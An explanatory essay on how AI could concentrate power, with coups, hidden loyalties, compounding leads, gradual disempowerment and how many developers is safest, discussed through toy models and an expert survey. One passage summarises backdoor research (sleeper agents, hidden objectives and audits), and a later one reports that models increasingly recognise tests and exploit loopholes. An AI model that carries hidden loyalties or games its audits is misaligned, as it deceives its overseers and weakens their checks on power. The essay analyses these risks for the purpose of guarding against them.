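The best-known version of this argument is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They worry about AI that is openly loyal to individual leaders, AI with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest systems. Davidson also discusses the argument in an interview on the AXRP podcast, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

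A government might openly build military AI to obey the head of state, whatever the law requires. These systems would carry out unlawful orders that human soldiers could refuse. Competition with another country could make this more likely, because the government might deploy military AI before it has agreed on safeguards.

Using one model in many posts also changes the earlier calculation. Suppose copies of one model replace all 20 commanders, and the model has a 90% chance of obeying an order to join a coup. The copies will usually respond alike, so the plotters would get all 20 almost 90% of the time, instead of 12%. But if developers had reliably trained the model to refuse, all 20 would refuse. Automating an army could therefore make a coup much easier or much harder, depending on how developers train the AI.

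An AI system with a hidden loyalty would seem to serve its users while secretly serving a person or small group. A few insiders at a developer might create one, and a government could then install it without knowing about the loyalty. If AI systems helped build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on.

Two experiments offer indirect evidence about how easily others could find and remove such a loyalty. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained language models to behave badly only when a certain signal appeared, and found that standard safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, gave a model a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the team that failed was the only one without access to the model's internal workings and training data.

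Neither experiment involved loyalty to a person, and both used models much weaker than those in the coup argument. The experiments do suggest that auditors need access from inside the company, which may be hard to arrange if the company's leaders are under suspicion.

### Unreleased models as a source of unchecked power

Davidson and his co-authors worry that the few people with access to a developer's unreleased models could use them to gain an advantage nobody else could match in strategy, persuasion, cyber attacks or weapons development.

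80,000 Hours compares the possible AI workforce with the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak. About 31,000 copies of an AI working at human speed day and night would supply as many hours as that workforce would at 40 hours a week each. Much of the project's labour went into building factories, so the comparison suits planning and programming better than physical work. Most of the employees didn't know they were helping to make a bomb, and a large workforce is a check on its leaders only if enough of its members understand what they are doing.

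*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) warns that companies could use internal models to accumulate power without outsiders noticing. Outsiders still learn little about how companies use these models, and Anthropic redacted much of METR's report, so the lack of known abuse is only weak evidence that none has happened.

Outsiders could check a leading company's power more easily before it gets far ahead. After that, their own tools might be too weak to detect a hidden loyalty in its models. 80,000 Hours suggests sharing the strongest capabilities widely when that is safe, and otherwise sharing them with several trusted bodies, such as Congress and auditors.

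### How a lead compounds

A company could also become dominant by growing faster than everyone else. Suppose a leader has two units of AI capability and a follower has one. If both grow by 40% a year, the leader always has twice as much, although the gap grows from 1 unit to 5.4 in five years.

If AI helps to improve AI, more capability brings faster growth. For example, if each company's annual growth rate is 20% times its current size, a leader of size 2 grows by 40% in the first year and a follower of size 1 grows by 20%.

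| Year | Leader, steady growth | Follower, steady growth | Ratio | Leader, growth rises with size | Follower, growth rises with size | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.4 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 8.2 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 7.7 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 21.6 | 2.7 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 10.8 | 5.4 | 2.0 | 114.7 | 4.1 | 27.9 |

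More generally, if growth rates are proportional to sizeᵃ, the ratio stays fixed when a is 0, widens when a is above 0 and narrows when a is below 0. The table uses values of 0 and 1 for a. Rapid growth alone therefore doesn't produce a runaway lead, because the company already ahead has to grow at a faster rate than its rivals.

The lead may also be temporary. Suppose the companies follow the accelerating path but neither can go beyond 100 units, perhaps because they run out of energy or useful data. The leader reaches that limit in the fifth year and the follower in the ninth. By the end of the eighth year, the leader's advantage has fallen to about 13%. The danger would then depend on what the leader could do during the few years when it was far ahead, and whether it could make the results permanent.

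If the follower also closes a tenth of the remaining gap each year by copying the leader, the ratio after five years is about 4 instead of 28. The short lag between closed and open models suggests that copying has a strong effect today. That effect might weaken if companies kept their best models to themselves.

### From a lead in AI to control of the economy

80,000 Hours uses "outgrowing the world" to describe one company or country becoming much richer than everyone else combined. At present, no company earns as much as 1% of world output and no country earns more than a quarter. If a company started with 1% and grew by 50% a year while the rest of the world grew by 3%, it would take about 12 years to reach half of world output and 24 years to reach 99%. A country that started with a quarter and grew by 10% a year would reach half in about 17 years.

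These are long times to keep a monopoly. The company would also need land, energy and minerals from other owners, who could raise prices or refuse to sell. Governments could tax it, break it up or stop it from trading. Economic dominance therefore offers more chances to intervene than a coup does, unless growth is far faster than in these examples or the company uses its early profits to influence the governments that could restrain it.

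Companies have used wealth and force to gain political power before. The English East India Company's army defeated the Mughal emperor and his allies, and in 1765 the company obtained the right to collect taxes in Bengal. It went on to govern much of India. Most of its soldiers were Indian, and many of them rebelled in 1857. The British government put down the rebellion and took over the company's territories in 1858.

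The company's history shows that a business can govern millions of people but may still depend on soldiers who can rebel and a state that can abolish it. A company with loyal AI soldiers might not fear a mutiny, but it would still have to deal with the state.

### Losing influence without a coup

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their societies without anyone plotting to take it. Governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because governments and markets can't work without them. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of GDP.

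Governments depend on people to pay taxes, provide security and apply the law. Productive citizens pay more tax, soldiers and police can refuse orders, and officials and judges use their discretion. If AI took over this work, a country could keep holding elections while its leaders had less and less to lose by ignoring the public.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, make a similar argument about incentives. They expect companies to hire fewer junior staff and then automate increasingly senior jobs, because firms that refuse will lose to cheaper competitors. Once powerful organisations no longer need people's work, they have less reason to invest in people. Drago and Laine compare this to the resource curse, in which governments funded by oil or minerals neglect their citizens.

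Suppose a training programme costs a government 10 and raises workers' incomes by 15%. If the government collects 80 in income tax from workers and the tax rises in proportion to their incomes, the programme brings in an extra 12 and pays for itself. If automation has cut that revenue to 20, the same programme brings in only 3. A government that cares about its citizens might still pay for it, but it would no longer have a financial reason to.

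Research on oil gives this analogy mixed support. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) found that states that relied on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) covered a much longer period and found that growing reliance on resources did not generally make countries more authoritarian. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one afterwards.

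Losing a financial motive therefore doesn't always destroy democracy. But oil states still need human soldiers and officials, so we can't learn from them what would happen in the more extreme situation that concerns Kulveit and colleagues, where a government needs neither its citizens' taxes nor their cooperation.

### Why gradual disempowerment may be hard to stop

Kulveit and colleagues warn that one remedy, taxing AI profits and sharing the money, could make people depend on the state for their income just as the state was coming to depend less on them. They also argue that a government that regulated AI content to prevent manipulation would gain more control over what people read and believe.

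Wages may also give little warning that people are losing economic power. Kulveit and colleagues describe a simulation, based on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise at first and then collapse before AI can do every task. Drago and Laine mention another of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, in which automation stalls before it is complete, and wages fall sharply but later recover. The direction of wages would therefore not show whether people were keeping their economic power or had lost it for good.

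Kulveit and colleagues propose measures that might work better, including AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes, and how much popular culture people still create. A steady shift from people to AI on these measures would be a reason to intervene while workers could still strike and voters could still replace a government.

This kind of gradual loss of control has no plotter, so removing one dangerous person would change little. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* classifies it as unintentional and multi-agent. The paper suggests that reducing the risk would largely involve managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people can still meet their basic needs.

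Drago and Laine have a more ambitious plan. They want to develop AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them, spread control of it widely, and strengthen democratic institutions. They also want to improve defences against AI catastrophes, partly because fear of catastrophe gives governments a reason to centralise control. Kulveit and colleagues are less hopeful, and write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

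### Would rivals, governments and the public resist?

A company planning to seize power would face rivals with similar AI, as well as courts, legislatures and an army, all of which would try hard to keep the power they have. If its closest rivals were only a few months behind, it would have to act within those months. The plotters would also have to trust their AI, and they might hesitate to give it control of an army if they suspected that it had aims of its own.

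80,000 Hours accepts that resistance could keep power distributed, since most of today's powerful people would lose if a small group took over. But it argues that AI could change things too quickly for them to respond, or that the group could use AI to mislead them. This argument is strongest if AI progress suddenly speeds up and companies keep it secret, and weaker if several companies advance together in public.

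A government's response to the danger could also concentrate power. In a fictional scenario by 80,000 Hours, the US government merges all American AI projects to stay ahead of China. The leading company gets three of the nine seats on the governing council and supplies the council's AI advisers. The company's executives then shape the council's decisions without a coup. Closer government supervision might prevent a company from seizing power but make it easier for officials to do so.

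In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for leaving out resistance. He argues that the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens the harm but none that slows it. In his view, people would interpret what was happening, organise against it and change its course.

The criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and that governments could use AI to predict and suppress protests. But they say much more about what would weaken resistance than about what would strengthen it.

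A strong movement against automation might preserve the public's influence, but it could also lead to major conflict. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society that expectations of advanced AI could cause before the technology arrives.

### Why capability is not authority

A company can't pass a law or command an army, even if it has excellent AI and a brilliant plan for taking power. Those powers belong to particular offices, and people obey officeholders partly because they accept that officeholders have the right to give orders.

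This objection is stronger against a seizure by a company than against one by a head of state. A president already has legal authority over the armed forces and may lack only their cooperation in an unlawful act, which AI could supply. Davidson and his co-authors therefore worry about presidents and generals as well as technology executives.

A company might also gain authority from those who already hold it. The East India Company got its right to tax Bengal from the emperor it had defeated. Similarly, elected leaders might keep their offices but follow advice from AI that served the company. 80,000 Hours also suggests that an actor with a large enough advantage could secretly build its own military force, though it calls this especially speculative.

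Mature democracies have very rarely had coups, and this may be the best evidence that authority is hard to seize. But their armies and governments consisted of people, so their record is weaker evidence about a country that has automated both. Nobody is known to have used AI to take control of a state, so the historical cases are analogies and can't provide a reliable probability.

### Does concentrated power have to end in catastrophe?

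Many companies have dominated an industry without overthrowing a government. In the extreme case that Stead and Hobbs describe, an actor would have to gain great power through AI, use it to disempower most people, and make the result last. If the chances of these steps were 20%, 30% and 50%, each given the steps before it, the chance of all three would be only 3%.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that each step towards a catastrophe needs its own evidence. They point out that handing decisions to AI doesn't by itself disempower people, who may still be able to overrule the AI, replace it or change the rules. For the same reason, evidence that AI does more of a company's work is not enough to show that people have lost control of the company.

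Proponents can reply that the three conditions tend to occur together. 80,000 Hours thinks that people willing to seize power are also more likely to abuse it. AI could then help them keep it, because strikes matter less when nobody needs human labour, and AI could keep enforcing a dictator's wishes after their death. If the last two chances in the example were 80% each, the total would be about 13%. So the disagreement is largely about how much one step raises the chance of the next.

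The answer also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki reserve "permanent human disempowerment" for cases in which humanity has no realistic way to regain its influence. A societal rupture can be temporary. If a small group used AI to rule a country for 20 years before a revolution removed it, humanity would not have been permanently disempowered, but the country would still have suffered a rupture because its old order did not recover by itself.

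## Is it safer to have one developer, a few or many?

If the worst danger is that a small group will use AI to seize power, dividing AI among many developers looks safer. But rivals may race each other, and every extra developer gives people who want to misuse AI another place to get it. People who favour one project, a few regulated developers or wide access disagree partly because they worry most about different dangers.

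### The case for one project

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers an extreme version, in which the US government takes direct control of AGI development. The project might use so much of the available computing power that nobody else could train a leading model.

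The main advantage of a monopoly is that it gives the developer more time. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, argues that a developer without close rivals could slow down while AI was rapidly improving itself. Even a pause of a few months could be hugely valuable. A sole developer could also ban the most dangerous uses of AI, and would find it easier to stop others stealing its models.

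The note proposes that several democracies run the project together, so that no single country controls the result. The project would be patterned on Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52% of the votes and could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders. The United States would therefore need at least five partners for a major decision, and any four founders could block one.

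Countries that stayed out of the project but stopped training leading models would still get cheap access to its AI and a share of the equity. Countries that kept training them would lose AI-related trade.

The best objection to any single project is that its rules may no longer constrain it once it succeeds. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes how the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government if its AI then improved fast enough. In the Intelsat plan, the United States would hold a majority of the votes and half the data centres, so it would be the member best placed to ignore the others.

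*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that an American crash programme to build superintelligence could provoke the race it was meant to win, because China does not yet appear bent on racing. Such a race could end in defeat by a rival, in war, or in humanity losing control of AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question whether the winner could completely dominate the losers. If it could not, the prize would be smaller than supporters of racing assume.

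Supporters of a single project can reply that a bigger lead allows more caution, as some of the race models suggest. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) treats this as a serious argument but gives reasons to doubt that the lead would grow. China might respond by merging its projects, and bureaucracy might slow the American project. A government that had justified the project by the need to beat China would also find it politically harder to pause.

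### The case for a few developers under common rules

The same 2024 analysis compares one Western project with several. Its firmest conclusion is that nobody should be confident that a single project would be better. It tentatively concludes that several would be better, because one would concentrate too much power.

Rival developers have the expertise to detect each other's misconduct and a reason to expose it. Competition also pushes them to sell their best systems instead of keeping them to themselves, so the rest of society doesn't fall as far behind. A government has limited attention, so several projects would probably stay more independent of it than one would.

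Competition can improve safety. Forethought suggests that companies may publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals, and may build safer products if customers can tell which products are safer. Anthropic searched for breaches after OpenAI reported one, which partly fits this argument.

Rising training costs may reduce the number of developers without creating a monopoly. Suppose training an AGI costs $50 billion and the whole market is worth $120 billion. Two equal developers would earn $60 billion each and cover their costs, but three would earn $40 billion each and lose money.

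Common rules would then have to limit the race. Forethought suggests requiring developers to get a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model. In Gan's illustrative scenario, a common pace made catastrophe far less likely.

Developers could also police each other. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) quotes an expert who suggests that developers form a mutual, an insurance company owned by its policyholders. Each developer would help pay for the others' accidents, so each would want the others to be careful. This could help prevent a power cut or a leak of customer records, but it would do less to prevent a catastrophe too large for any insurer to pay for.

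This approach depends on good rules. Forethought accepts that regulation is difficult in such a new field and could waste time and safety resources without preventing disaster. Having several developers also means having more security systems, and a thief may need to break only the weakest. Forethought thinks the US government could secure several projects, but says its own researchers are not experts on this. A single project might be harder to steal from, but thieves would have more reason to try.

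A government that regulates badly would probably run a single project badly too, so it is unfair to compare a well-run version of one arrangement with a badly run version of the other. Advocates on both sides can easily make this mistake.

Forethought's 2026 note tentatively concludes instead that an international project would be the best feasible option. The two conclusions are partly compatible, because foreign governments could restrain an international project in ways that nobody could restrain a purely American one. But the 2026 note still lists concentration of power among the main concerns. Forethought presents both pieces as rough work.

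### The case for wide access

In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that publishing model weights would be safer than keeping them secret, because outsiders can examine an open model and find its faults, and no company can cut off the people who rely on it. He accepted that some people would misuse open models, but argued that governments and large institutions could use their greater computing power to restrain them if everyone had models of a similar generation.

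Access also matters to countries without a leading developer. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. In a foreword to the report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, calls for "responsible openness" of models and fair access to computing power and data. A country without a leading developer may see a monopoly run by nine rich democracies as little better than one run by a single rich democracy.

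Zuckerberg's argument works best where defenders can use extra computing power to counter an attack, for example by finding and fixing software faults before criminals can exploit them. It is much weaker for a new pathogen, where one successful attacker could do enormous harm before anyone responded. A developer also can't recall a model after publishing it, and users can remove its safeguards.

Meta has commercial reasons to favour openness, since it makes its money from advertising, not from selling access to models. In an August 2026 statement quoted by Rendall and colleagues, Zuckerberg also stressed "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Slowing rivals is hard to combine with releasing open models, because rivals can download them too.

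*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging openness by marginal risk, meaning the danger an open model adds beyond that already posed by closed models, search engines and other tools. This test is fair for any one model, but it can miss a large increase in risk that builds up over many releases, each adding little to the one before.

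### A toy calculation

An invented calculation shows how the safest number of developers depends on which danger is largest. Suppose n equal developers create three kinds of risk:

- Seizure adds 0.10/n, because each developer has less power when there are more of them.
- Racing adds b(1 − 1/n), which is zero for a lone developer and approaches b as the number grows.
- Misuse adds 0.005n, because each developer gives more people access.

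The total is the sum of the three. The table shows it for a dangerous race (b = 0.10) and a mild one (b = 0.02).

| Developers | Seizure | Misuse | Racing if b = 0.10 | Total if b = 0.10 | Racing if b = 0.02 | Total if b = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 0.5% | 0% | 10.5% | 0% | 10.5% |
| 3 | 3.3% | 1.5% | 6.7% | 11.5% | 1.3% | 6.2% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 5.0% | 9.0% | 15.0% | 1.8% | 7.8% |

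A single developer is safest only if the race is dangerous, with b above 0.09. If the race is mild, three developers are safer than one or ten. With b = 0.02, the total risk is lowest with four developers, at 6.0%.

Having many developers is never the safest choice here, because each one adds to the risk of misuse. Even if racing added no risk, the safest number would be four or five. But if better defences cut the misuse term to a tenth, ten developers would be safer than three in the mild race (3.3% risk against 4.8%).

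None of these numbers is an estimate, and the formula leaves out a lot. It gives a lone developer no racing risk, but if a single American project had one Chinese competitor, there would be two developers. It also omits accidents unrelated to racing, such as a lone developer losing control of its AI, which could still happen.

The misuse term uses the number of developers as a measure of access, which can be badly wrong. One developer that publishes its weights may give more people access than ten that check their customers carefully. The formula also leaves out developers who catch each other's mistakes, and shared suppliers whose mistakes can affect every developer.

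Adding the three risks treats them as equally bad, although a permanent dictatorship would be far worse than an attack from which a country recovers. If only permanent harm counted and misuse never caused any, each extra developer would lower the total whenever b was below 0.10. Someone who cares mainly about the very long term might therefore prefer more developers than someone who wants to avoid any rupture.

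The formula also treats all single projects as equally dangerous. If good safeguards halved the seizure term, a lone developer's total risk would fall from 10.5% to 5.5%, a larger improvement than moving from one developer to three in the mild race. Forethought also argues, without numbers, that the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement matters much more than the choice between them.

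### What 272 experts thought

Researchers can't get the missing numbers from historical data, so some have asked experts. Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. They recruited 272 experts on AI risk from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. Of those experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

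The experts considered 24 kinds of risk, but rated severity only for those they knew about. For each, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that might occur by 2030. The top level, catastrophe, included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or similarly severe harm to things like democracy. They rated each risk twice, once assuming that governments and organisations carry on as they are, and once assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective efforts to reduce risk.

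The table gives the results for the risks closest to the three in the toy calculation.

| Risk | Experts with relevant knowledge | Average chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |

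The first two intervals overlap almost completely, so the experts did not clearly rank either centralised power or competition above the other. The intervals show only the uncertainty in the panel's average. Individual experts disagreed more widely, especially about the probability of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues found that this disagreement was greater for risks without a historical record, including power centralisation.

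In the written comments, one expert expected commercial pressure to make firms release models they knew would probably do great harm. The expert who suggested the mutual insurer thought instead that the industry could avoid such disasters with only a little coordination. When all 272 chose the three risks that worried them most, 23.5% included power centralisation, and no risk was chosen by more than 26.8%.

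Pragmatic efforts lowered the experts' average estimate by about ten percentage points for competition but only seven for power centralisation, even though competition started lower. The experts may think that races are easier to control than monopolies. One commented that pragmatic measures target safety rather than competition, and that antitrust law moves slowly. But the survey didn't specify which measures it meant, so the experts may have had different policies in mind.

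### What the ratings can and cannot show

The ratings show that people who study these risks take both racing and centralised power seriously, which is evidence against any plan that treats either as negligible. They are much weaker evidence about how likely a catastrophe is.

The experts had no record of accurate forecasting, and people who agree to take a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Most participants (79%) came from Europe or North America. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but these were for far worse events, such as 800 million deaths.

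The categories also don't match the dangers in this debate. "Power centralisation" included unfair distribution of wealth, and one expert discussed the financial losses if large companies drove AI start-ups out of business. The study rated an authoritarian takeover of one country as "severe" and only a global one as "catastrophic". The 18% could therefore include economic losses without any seizure of power, and could leave out a successful coup, so it isn't the chance that someone will use AI to seize a state.

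Adding the three averages to get a total would also be a mistake, because experts could have counted the same disaster in two categories. For example, competition could lead a company to release an unsafe model that someone then uses in a devastating cyberattack. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the chance that at least one catastrophe would happen.

The ratings can't supply values for the toy formula either, because the experts rated only one world, with roughly today's developers. In a more useful survey, the same experts would rate worlds with one, five and fifty developers. They would also say which safeguards work, which they weren't asked in this survey. They finished the survey before the breaches and pauses of 2026, so their views may have changed since.

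### Measures that don't depend on the number

Some measures could make several of these arrangements safer, which is useful when nobody knows the best number of developers. Each measure can also make another danger worse.

| Measure | Risk it mainly reduces | Risk it may increase |
|---|---|---|
| Outside auditors | Racing and seizure | Misuse, if more people can leak an unreleased model |
| Shared access for overseers | Seizure | Misuse through leaks, and racing if rivals also get access |
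| Divided authority inside a developer | Seizure | Racing, if slow decisions let rivals catch up |
| Defences before capability spreads | Misuse | Seizure, if a few organisations get the strongest AI first |

Auditors can reduce racing by showing each developer that its rivals are keeping to a common pace, and they can check models for hidden loyalties. 80,000 Hours considers audits of a model's aims one of the more achievable safeguards against concentrated power, but warns that people in authority could remove safeguards that became inconvenient. An auditor whom the company hires and can dismiss, as the White House accord appears to allow, is therefore a weaker safeguard than one who answers to someone else.

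Audits can also give false reassurance. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them, so an auditor may miss a dangerous capability. If every developer used the same auditor, all of them could miss the same danger, as happened with Irregular's faulty test environment.

Shared access would let courts, legislators and inspectors use AI nearly as capable as the developer's own, so they could check the advice they received from the developer's systems. Forethought goes further and suggests making the leading developer sell its rivals the weights of older models trained with a tenth of the "effective" computing power of its best one. Effective computing power includes the gains from better algorithms as well as more chips.

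If the leader's effective computing power grew tenfold a year, rivals could buy models about a year behind its best. If AI sped up research until growth was tenfold a month, those models would be only a month behind. The rule therefore limits the leader's advantage in capability even during very rapid progress, when a lead of months could be decisive. But narrowing the lead could make the race more dangerous, and someone could steal the weights from any of the buyers.

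Developers can divide authority by giving different people the power to train a model, approve its release and change its instructions. In the Intelsat plan, each of the nine founding countries would hold part of the encrypted weights, and unlocking them would take six countries. If each country had an independent 20% chance of joining an illegitimate attempt, enough would join only 0.3% of the time, compared with 20% if one country could unlock the weights alone. If each had an independent 80% chance of approving a legitimate request, the request would succeed 91% of the time.

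The number of consents required matters a great deal. The plan also gives the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches for the data centres. If any one of the nine could use them alone, and each had a 2% chance of doing so by mistake in a given year, the chance of at least one mistaken shutdown that year would be about 17%. A mistaken shutdown would be far less harmful than a seizure of power, but it could let a less careful rival take the lead. Splitting the weights may also give little protection while a model is running, because the computers then need them in usable form. Forethought proposes the split only if it is technically feasible.

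Defenders can prepare in the time between when a dangerous capability first appears and when it spreads widely. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this period an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). During it, a developer could help hospitals and power companies fix software faults before criminals have a model that can find them. Open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones, so a hospital that needed six months to update its systems would be exposed for about two months.

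A longer delay before release would give defenders more time, but it would also give the developer more time with a model nobody else could match. The developer would have to choose who got early access, and would probably start with large companies and government agencies. Including independent overseers in that first group would reduce the danger of a seizure of power, provided they could keep the model secure.
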